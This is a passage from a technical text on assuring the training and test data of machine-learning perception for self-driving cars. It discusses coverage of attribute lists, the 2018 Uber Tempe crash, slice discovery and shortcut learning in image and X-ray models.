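Calling a cell impossible removes it from the calculation. On the stop-sign list, a team might rule out glare in the dark because the sun has set. This eliminates 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 cells, a quarter of the total. But oncoming headlights can dazzle a camera at night, so the argument works only if "glare" means glare from the sun. Cheng and colleagues similarly exclude driving in the second lane of a road with one lane on each side, but a car can cross into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry.

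A team can also exclude cells because the car won't operate in those conditions. Dense fog accounts for 432 of the original cells. If the team has already removed the 108 of these that combine glare with darkness, excluding dense fog removes another 324, or about 19% of the original total. The exclusion depends on the car recognising dense fog and stopping safely before it reaches a junction. If it detects fog with the same camera that has trouble seeing the signs, it may also fail to recognise that the fog is dense enough to require stopping. The team therefore needs test data from the boundary of the operating domain, even if it needs none from deep inside the excluded region.

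Arguing that a gap is harmless is harder, because the car may encounter the missing combination. Suppose the team has no images of severely damaged signs in light rain with low sun, but the detector does well on damaged signs in light rain, on damaged signs in low sun and on undamaged signs in both. The team can infer that the missing combination is safe too only by assuming that there is no three-way interaction, and it has no data on the one combination that would reveal it. A simulator or a test track could provide some.

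Gaps often occur because the missing data is rare or expensive to collect, but they can still be harmful. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car driving on an icy road in fog and rain, with its high beam on, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. They expect development data to lack such a scene, but say that good verification data may include it. They also discuss JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians that shows only a limited range of crossings. A team can reasonably use JAAD to save money, but must still justify the limited range for its own car.

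Each exclusion also raises coverage without adding an image. Suppose a team has filled 1,300 of the 1,728 stop-sign cells, or 75%. If it declares 400 of the empty cells impossible or outside the domain, its coverage rises to 1,300 of 1,328, or 98%. The team should report both figures and list the excluded cells with the reason for each, so that a reviewer can put the doubtful ones back and recalculate.

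## Circularity in the choice of attributes

The stop-sign team could fill all 1,728 cells on its list and still have no image of a stop sign in front of a red wall. Background is not on the list, so nobody would notice. The objection to relative completeness is that this happens at every step:

1. Engineers choose a list L of attributes.
2. They collect images until every cell of L is full.
3. They tag each image with the attributes on L and nothing else.
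4. They test the detector, and look for gaps, cell by cell.

If the engineers leave out an attribute at step 1, the later steps cannot restore it, because every coverage measure is calculated from the tags alone. Replacing each photograph of a sign in front of a red wall with one that has the same tags but a hedge behind the sign would not change any coverage score, so even a score of 100% is no evidence about backgrounds.

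Test results can change with the background, but without a background tag nobody will see why. If the detector misses every sign in front of a red wall, and 1% of the images in each cell show such a sign, the miss rate in every cell rises by about one percentage point. A team that allows a 5% miss rate would probably attribute the increase to ordinary error.

### A list for every dataset

A list of attributes can also be too coarse for full coverage to be meaningful. If the only attribute is time of day, with the levels "day" and "night", two photographs are enough for full coverage. Every dataset is complete relative to some list, since a team can always write the list from the data it already has. A claim of completeness is therefore informative only if the team names the list and gives a reason for choosing it.

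Merging levels has a similar effect, because it can remove an empty cell by combining it with a neighbour that contains data. A team might do this innocently, for example by merging light and medium fog because the labellers kept disagreeing about which was which.

### What the design left out in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the software in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", then predicted each object's path partly from a goal typical of its class. For example,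 it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, from her observed movement, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. This is what happened to the woman:

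| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
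| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

By the point shown in the last row, the car could have avoided her only by braking harder than the design allowed. The software suppressed braking for a second, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

If somebody had checked Uber's test data against the software's own categories, they could have found many examples of each, from vehicles and bicycles following their lanes to pedestrians at crosswalks. There was no category for a person crossing in the middle of a block. Adding "pedestrian away from a crosswalk" might not have helped much, because people standing on the pavement would have counted towards it. A labeller would also have had to categorise a woman pushing a bicycle as either a pedestrian or a bicyclist, and the count would not have distinguished her from an ordinary example of either.

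The investigation concerned the software's design, so applying its findings to attribute lists is an inference. The missing goal also only partly explains the crash. NTSB gives the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. After the crash, Uber let the software assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and made it keep an object's history when the object's class changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version in simulation and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so we can't tell from this simulation how much the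 missing goal contributed.

People at Uber already knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the block. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and the company's training prepared operators for them. But the part of the design that assigned goals did not reflect this knowledge.

### Circular reasoning and ordinary assumptions

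A defender of relative completeness could reply that every safety claim depends on some assumption, so depending on a list is nothing special. The reply is correct only for lists that could reveal a gap. If a warehouse clerk lists what is on the shelves and then checks the shelves against that list, he will never find anything missing. Checking them against the suppliers' invoices could reveal missing stock, although this assumes that the invoices are right.

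A safety case must claim both that the data covers the list L and that L contains the conditions that matter. Counting images supports the first claim, but the argument becomes circular when the team offers that count as its reason for believing the second. If the team has a separate reason to believe the second claim, such as a source of conditions that it did not write and could not edit, full coverage of L is evidence that the data covers the conditions that matter. A reviewer can ask whether that source could have included a condition missing from the data. If it could not, checking the data against it provides no evidence that the data is sufficient.

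Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, include a separate claim that the input domain is well enough defined, because the completeness of the requirements, the training data and the test data all depend on it. They also accept that some ignorance cannot be resolved from inside a system and requires an outside perspective with access to other knowledge. Outside perspectives differ greatly in what they can contribute, and none is fully independent.

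### Where else the attributes can come from

A published taxonomy is the easiest outside source to obtain. The British Standards Institution's BSI PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 both divide an operational design domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Their committees never saw the stop-sign team's data, so comparing the team's list with these taxonomies can reveal attributes the team missed. For example, the weather conditions include snowfall, which is missing from the stop-sign list. But the taxonomies were meant to describe where a vehicle operates, not to predict what confuses a particular detector, so they are unlikely to lead anyone to consider red walls. If all manufacturers adopt the same taxonomy, they will also share its omissions.

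An ontology adds relations between the things it names. It might specify that a pedestrian can push, carry or pull something, and can be on a pavement, a crossing or the carriageway. A program can then generate combinations that nobody wrote down. Five kinds of road user, six places and four kinds of object make 120 combinations, which could include a pedestrian pushing a bicycle along the carriageway. Burton and Herd accept standardised ontologies as evidence that the input domain is well defined. But the program only recombines concepts that somebody entered, so it cannot generate a combination involving an electric scooter from an ontology that predates them. Somebody also has to separate the dangerous combinations from the implausible ones, and may discard some dangerous ones by mistake.

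Hazard analysis, which added distance to the stop-sign list earlier, works back from harm to its causes. It is good at finding conditions whose connection with an accident is easy to explain, but much weaker at finding those that matter only because of something odd a network has learned.

Accident records include real events whether or not anyone had imagined them, but a short history can reveal little, as Uber's records show. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's test cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. One test car hit a bent bollard, and another hit a parked car after the operator swerved. In the other two incidents, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary car. A team that built its attribute list from these records would have worried about being hit from behind. None of the 37 was a collision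 with a crossing pedestrian, but if such collisions made up 8% of all incidents, 37 independent records would still contain none about 5% of the time. National accident statistics cover many more crashes, including many with pedestrians, but they mostly describe human drivers, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that only software makes.

A separate review team can challenge the list of attributes directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. They organise such challenges around defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, for example "the list omits background". An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim, for example "the people who wrote the list also collected the data". Bloomfield and colleagues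 suggest building a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim. They also held two workshops where outside experts from the United States and Germany joined people from the British defence ministry to look for defeaters in the templates.

If the reviewers write their own list of conditions before they see the team's, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose the team lists 30 conditions and the reviewers list 24, of which 18 are on both lists. The reviewers found 60% of the team's conditions. If they also found 60% of all the conditions that matter, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. However, engineers with similar training tend to think of the same obvious conditions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

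Like accident records, field observations can reveal a condition nobody has thought of, but they don't require a crash. They are slow, may arrive only after the car is on the road, and have to be passed on by somebody. Uber's operators could tag unusual events on a tablet in the car, and some had seen people cross in the middle of the block. An observation like that helps only if somebody compares it with the list and has the authority to change the list.

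### Searching the errors for missing attributes

A team can also start from the detector's mistakes and look for what they have in common. A class can contain subgroups nobody has labelled, so that a good overall score hides bad results in one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They tried three remedies. A specialist can list the subgroups more fully and label the test data accordingly, though the researchers concede that this is limited by what the specialist understands. A person can look through the errors for patterns, or a program can group the images automatically.

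Their best-known result came from looking through the errors of a model meant to recognise collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled the test images for drains. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without, who were untreated and in the most danger. The overall figure stayed high because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

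A simple clustering program would have suggested the same conclusion. In the group of images where the model made many errors, 17% showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group where it made few. The program was of little use on a second dataset, of bones and joints, because metal implants, which affected the model's performance there, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

Researchers now call such subgroups slices, and *VISLIX* (2025) describes two main ways of searching for them. One is to search combinations of recorded attributes for high error rates, which produces readable results. For example, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports a weak slice of partly hidden people in sharp images. But as the title indicates, somebody chose the dimensions beforehand, so the circularity remains. *Beyond Metadata*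 (2026) warns that the failures that matter in medical imaging do not always match the metadata developers have.

The other approach clusters images by their embeddings and needs no tags. But training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so a subtle difference in how a machine took the X-rays may be hard to see in the embedding even when it causes errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls this weakness a paradox.

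*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested how much these methods miss by deliberately giving models weaknesses, training them on wrong labels for certain kinds of image. Four clustering-type methods found between 43% and 88% of the weaknesses on simple artificial pictures, but only between 9% and 48% on real photographs, even with a more lenient definition of "found". The methods also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, as a real detector probably does.

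Reported results are better for newer methods, including some for object detectors like the stop-sign detector. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a set of real detector failures annotated by experts, and reports that repairing models with the slices it discovered significantly improved detection. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports slices whose members mostly share a single known failure. These benchmarks consist of failures that people had already identified, so they are a doubtful guide to how well the methods find failures that nobody has identified.

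### Slices that fail by chance

A program that searches thousands of slices will find bad ones even if the detector has no particular weakness. If a detector misses 5% of signs everywhere and is tested on 1,000 slices of 100 independent images each, about 28 slices will show a miss rate of 10% or more by chance. Some methods make this worse by selecting images that the model got wrong. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would make the model appear to fail on all such pictures.

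In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) used a language model to test a way to filter out differences in error rate that arise by chance. They compared error rates on questions with and without each property from a fixed yes/no list, then shuffled the labels many times to see how large a difference chance could produce. To pass, a property's difference had to exceed a threshold based on the shuffled labels, then reach at least ten percentage points in the same direction on a separate set of questions.

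The procedure worked when the effect was large. In a test where some questions were designed to require longer chains of lookups, it confirmed that the model got 65% of those questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, the established tool SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but the procedure confirmed none of the 48 properties tested. Standard statistical tests didn't confirm any of them either.

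The samples contained only 150 and 115 questions, so the results do not show that SliceLine's groups were false alarms. In simulations of the same size, the procedure confirmed a true difference of ten percentage points less than 4% of the time, and it reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was roughly 36 to 47 points. If a stop-sign detector missed 15% of signs in one slice instead of 5%, that would be a serious violation, but a test set that small would very probably not confirm it.

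Repantis and colleagues require the auditor to fix the rule for choosing the properties before looking at the errors being tested. This protects against chance patterns, but it means that somebody must again write the list in advance, though the auditor may base it on errors from other examples. A stop-sign team can have a program group the signs missed on one set of drives, then ask an engineer what the signs in a group have in common. If she says "red walls", the team photographs 200 signs in front of red walls on new drives. If the detector misses 30 of them, background belongs on the list, but if it misses nine, the pattern was probably due to chance.

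All of this requires images of the condition. If no image shows a sign in front of a red wall, there are no errors from that condition to group.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Reviewers can get a rough idea of what the list still lacks by counting rare conditions in field events, such as occasions when the detector missed a sign. Suppose they review 2,000 events, record the condition responsible for each, and add every new condition to the list. In the end, 40 conditions have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

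Pr(the next event shows a new condition) ≈ conditions seen exactly once ÷ events reviewed = 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%.

To see why, suppose that one of the 2,000 events, picked at random, had come last. It would have been new to the reviewers only if its condition appeared nowhere among the other 1,999. That is true of the 40 events whose conditions occurred only once, so the chance is 40 in 2,000.

At this rate, the next 100 events should include about two new conditions. If 20 conditions occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.9% for the rate. The estimate doesn't identify the new conditions or measure how dangerous they are, and a condition present in 2% of events could account for much more than 2% of the risk.

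The reasoning assumes that the order of the events makes no difference, so the next event must come from the same mixture as the last 2,000. Events from an Arizona summer are no evidence about a Michigan winter. Uber's 50,000 trips along one route gave it plenty of experience there but very little of anywhere else. Events from the same drive are also a problem because they can share a cause. If one dirty lens causes 30 missed signs in an afternoon, the reviewers count 30 events when they have in effect seen only one.

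The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers categorise events. If they use the coarse list and file everything under "weather", "lighting" or "obstruction", each category will soon have hundreds of events. No condition will have occurred exactly once, so the estimate will be 0% regardless of what happens on the road. Very fine categories raise the estimate, because no two events are identical in every detail. The team should therefore fix the level of detail before the review and report it with the result.

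Finally, the estimate depends on reviewers recognising new conditions. A reviewer who watches a woman push a bicycle across the road and records "bicycle" has counted a new condition as a familiar one. If the reviewers misclassified another 40 one-off conditions in this way, the estimate should have been 4%. Part of the remedy is to have two people describe each event in their own words before either sees the list, and to look closely at the events they describe differently.

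## Shortcuts and spurious correlations in data that meets its coverage requirement

Suppose the stop-sign team adds background to its list and collects images until no cell is empty. Most stop signs stand at junctions, so a detector trained on this data could still learn to recognise junctions instead, and it would usually be right about the signs. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the task is about, and they call its association with the label a spurious correlation. Full coverage doesn't prevent shortcuts, because a shortcut depends on how often each combination occurs, while coverage only requires enough images of each.

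### A dataset with no empty cells

To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine a classifier that receives a picture of a road sign with its surroundings and decides whether it is a stop sign. The team has 10,000 training images:

| | At a junction | On an open road |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4,750 | 250 |
| Another sign | 250 | 4,750 |

There are 5,000 images of each label and 5,000 of each background, so the data looks balanced to anyone who counts labels and backgrounds separately. The smallest groups, which include stop signs on open roads (perhaps at roadworks), still have 250 images each. Each group could also contain every pair of levels of rain, fog, glare and the other listed conditions, since 18 images are enough for that.

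The rule "call it a stop sign if it stands at a junction" is right on 4,750 + 4,750 = 9,500 images, or 95%. It gets every image right in the two large groups and every image wrong in the two small ones. If the team sets aside test images at random, the rule will score about 95% on those too. It also finds 95% of the stop signs, the share set by the detector's first safety requirement, though it mistakes 5% of the other signs for stop signs.

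The rule's success depends on the proportions staying the same. In an area where 30% of stop signs stand on open roads, the rule would find only 70% of the signs. The real detector has to draw a box around each sign, so it can't rely on the junction alone, but a junction could still raise its confidence in a box with a low score.

### Why training can settle on the background

Training adjusts a network *h* to reduce its average loss on the training images,

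L(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for an output when the correct label is *y*. The formula takes no account of how the network arrives at its output. A common choice of penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A network that only recognises the background, and gives 95% to the label that usually goes with it, has a loss of

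−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199.

Learning the background therefore removes about 71% of the loss. If junctions are easier to learn than small, distant signs, the network will probably learn them first. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the 500 exceptions, and a large network can reduce it by memorising them.

Better training would not always help, because the best possible predictor for this data sometimes uses the background. Suppose a sign is so far away that its appearance alone identifies it correctly only 80% of the time. If it is a stop sign at distant roadworks, its appearance favours the correct answer by 4 to 1, but the open road behind it favours another sign by 19 to 1. If the two clues are independent given the kind of sign, the combined odds are 4 to 19, so the probability of a stop sign is only 17%. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore choose the other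 sign, even though the appearance correctly indicated a stop sign. Without the correlation in the training data, it would have given a stop sign a probability of 80%.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, a dataset with the same 95% correlation. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto water or forest backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The dataset has 4,795 training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56, so the dataset would pass a requirement of 50 images for every combination of bird type and background.

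A network trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four groups, was only 60.0%. After a single pass through the training data, these figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Random guessing would have classified about half of each group correctly. A network that labelled every bird a landbird would also have had very low worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy could not have exceeded about 77%. The most likely explanation is that the network learned to classify images by their backgrounds before it learned to recognise the birds.

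Sagawa and colleagues then tried group-robust training, which minimises the average loss in the worst group instead of the average over all images:

min over h of max over g of L_g(h),

where L_g is the average loss in group *g*. With ordinary settings this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, but it made no difference on a second dataset, of celebrity faces. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is little left to minimise. The method worked much better when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the data so closely. After one pass, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.0% and the average was 93.2%.

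This remedy requires knowing the groups in advance, though not perfectly. In the face dataset, hair colour correlates with gender. The researchers replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as "eyeglasses". Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender itself and 37.8% with ordinary training. A stop-sign team might therefore benefit from listing "number of roads visible" even if it never thought of "junction", but its list must include something related to the shortcut.

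### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Shortcuts also arise in data that nobody designed to contain them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital correctly identified it in more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images.

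A network trained to find pneumonia in images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on a combined test set. At Mount Sinai alone its AUC was 0.805, and at NIH alone it was 0.733. The combined figure can be higher than both because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients raises it, regardless of what their images show. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

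The researchers then tested this explanation by changing the proportions. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
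| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every set contains patients with and without pneumonia from both hospital systems. In the set with rates of 9% and 1%, the smallest group has 100 patients, so a coverage check with a threshold of 50 would pass it as well as the balanced set. Yet models trained on the uneven sets looked better in tests at the original hospitals and did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the performance gap between the original hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four uneven sets and absent for the balanced one.

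Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Removing the tokens would have left other clues to the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach, using positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from NIH. Their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*,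 Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found high accuracy on sources used in training and poor accuracy on new ones.

A coverage check could have caught this if the team had listed "source" and counted it together with the label, because no image was both COVID-positive and from NIH. But DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positive and negative images from a single Spanish region, and these too did much worse elsewhere. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also notes. For example, doubling every number in the stop-sign table would not change the junction rule's accuracy.

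### Models that pass the same test and fail differently

In these examples, the shortcut improves the score on data like the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Some of these models may use the sign and others the junction, and testing on held-out data doesn't show which one a model uses.

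D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test was only weakly related to accuracy on the pixelated images, so choosing the model with the best standard score would not have reliably selected the most robust one.

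They found something similar with ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two stop-sign detectors with identical test results could therefore differ in safety if the team changes its camera supplier.

The AMLAS claim of sufficient data concerns only a model the team could develop, so it can be true if one of 50 random seeds produces a detector that reads the signs, even when the car gets a detector from another seed. The team's evidence about shortcuts has to come from the network in the car.

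### Results on recent vision and driving models

Newer models train on far more varied data, but they still make mistakes that look like shortcuts. For example, a model might say it is raining because somebody is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For each suspected shortcut, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

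They tested 15 models on the 124 cases that remained. None scored above 37.9% on the original images, and guessing would have scored 40.7%. The researchers had chosen images that a strong model had already got wrong, so this result is less bad than it sounds. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the scores ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the newest models do.

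Training one of the models on some of the generated images raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on shortcuts it had not trained on, but its overall performance fell by 14%. Shortcuts often give the right answer, so a team that trains a detector to ignore them may have to accept a lower average score.

Choosing a model by its average score is also risky. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object can both mislead a model about the type of car. For example, a country car might appear in a city street beside a traffic light. Three models scored between 83% and 85% on a standard recognition test, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

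Larger models generally did better on the standard test (a rank correlation of 0.68), but model size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). The amount of training data correlated moderately with worst-group accuracy (0.41). These comparisons are between existing models that differ in many ways, so we can't conclude from the last figure that adding data would help a particular detector.

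Direct evidence from driving is more limited. Some developers train a single network, called an end-to-end planner, to plan a path from camera images by imitating recorded human drivers. A planner might learn to slow down near a certain kind of building because drivers in the recordings often did. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public planner called SparseDrive on 81 frames of recorded driving. The researchers removed one detected object at a time, such as a parked vehicle, and measured how much the planned path changed.

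On average, objects that could physically matter had 9.5 times as much influence as objects that could not, but in some frames an irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a relevant one. When the researchers suppressed the suspicious objects, the planner's distance from the human driver's path, its usual error measure, changed by less than 0.1 metres, so a team that looked only at this measure would miss the problem.

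*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method to reduce dependence on spurious correlations. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether vision-language models improve driving through causal reasoning or through shortcuts in the language, because standard driving metrics can't separate the two.

### Whether York's definition of completeness already covers this

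One defence of relative completeness is that data with a spurious correlation isn't complete. Ashmore and colleagues define completeness to cover combinations of features, and say that a dataset with "an inappropriate correlation between image background and type of animal" would not be complete. By this definition, the 10,000 sign images are incomplete even though no cell is empty.

The reply is correct about the definition, but reporting coverage does not show that a team's data meets that definition. In the stop-sign table, coverage is 100% and the correlation coefficient between background and label is 0.90. If each of the four groups had 2,500 images, coverage would still be 100%, but the correlation coefficient would be zero.

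To find the correlation, the team must count how often each attribute appears with each label. A team could fill every cell on the stop-sign list using only images of stop signs, but it would then not know whether the images without stop signs show the same backgrounds.

The team must also count combinations of attributes. Suppose 95% of stop signs appear either in rain at night or in dry weather by day, while 95% of other signs appear either in rain by day or in dry weather at night. If each of these conditions is equally common, neither rain nor darkness alone is correlated with the label, but together they predict it 95% of the time. Counting every combination soon becomes impractical. Splitting the 1,728 cells by two backgrounds and two labels gives 6,912 groups to compare.

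Even this check finds only correlations among attributes on the list. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common, without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. A team could plausibly list "department" as an attribute, but it is hard to imagine anyone listing "inverted colours" beforehand.

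Someone also has to decide which correlations are inappropriate. Stop signs are more common at junctions than on open roads, so removing that correlation makes the data less representative. The team could remove it by discarding images until each group had 250, but that would leave only 1,000 of the 10,000. Collecting another 4,500 images for each small group would be expensive, and counting each image in the small groups 19 times during training would add no new examples. In a sensible safety case, the team would explain which correlations it kept and why it expects them to hold wherever the car drives.

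### Tests that a safety case can add

Since the counts can't show which features a detector uses, the team has to test the detector. The simplest step is to report worst-group accuracy beside the average. The junction rule would score 0% on its worst group and 95% on average. To measure worst-group accuracy, the team needs tags for the groups and enough test images in the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues could make their test groups more even in size for the bird dataset because they composed the pictures themselves, but they could not create more photographs of blond men for the face dataset.

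Low worst-group accuracy also doesn't show what caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined errors by CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, that existing benchmarks had attributed mainly to the background. It found that the real causes included unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar categories. A team that collected new backgrounds in response to such errors could waste money.

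Attribution checks look for the cause by estimating which parts of an image influenced the output. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the most influential pixels. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the X-rays as well as the lungs. However, an attribution is only a hypothesis. In the SpuriVerse project, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its errors to shortcuts, and human reviewers agreed in only 194 cases.

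An object can also have a strong influence on a model's output for good reason. Guo and colleagues tested a simple planner with built-in shortcuts on 400 artificial scenes in which they knew which objects should matter. When they flagged the most influential objects, they found 92% of the shortcuts, but only 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, because real hazards are influential too. When they flagged only influential objects that could not physically affect the car, 95% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, and they found 89% of all the shortcuts. This criterion would be a poor fit for the stop-sign detector, because a stop sign should make the car stop even though it is a stationary object beside the road that the car will never hit.

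A counterfactual edit tests a suspected cause directly by changing only one thing in an image. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Because a clumsy edit can change a detector's output for reasons unrelated to the suspected shortcut, they also swapped random patches of the same size. Those swaps had much less effect, so tampering with the image did not alone explain the change.

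The choice of edits can make the test meaningless. Guo and colleagues describe a repair that hides every object it classifies as physically irrelevant. If the test then removes those same objects, nothing changes for the planner, and it gets a perfect stability score of 1.00 even if the classification was wrong. That repair also hid 67% of all objects in the scenes. A detector that never reports anything would be perfectly stable too, so the stop-sign team should also edit the sign out of some images and check that the detector stops reporting it.

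Teams can also look for shortcuts in the dataset before training the final model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one irrelevant difference, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. As with an attribute list, someone has to choose which differences to test.

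Testing on data from somewhere new can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified, but only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. A model that used these clues could keep its score at a new hospital without using signs of disease. Similarly, a stop-sign detector that relies on junctions will probably pass a test in a second British city, because stop signs stand at junctions there too.

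The stop-sign team could instead photograph signs at junctions and edit each picture to put the same sign on an open road. If the detector finds the sign in both versions of 59 independent pairs, the team can claim with 95% confidence that this change of background makes it miss fewer than 5% of the signs it would otherwise find. The claim applies only to the network the team tested, so the team would have to repeat the test after retraining with a different random seed.

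## Label errors in the data and in the attribute tags

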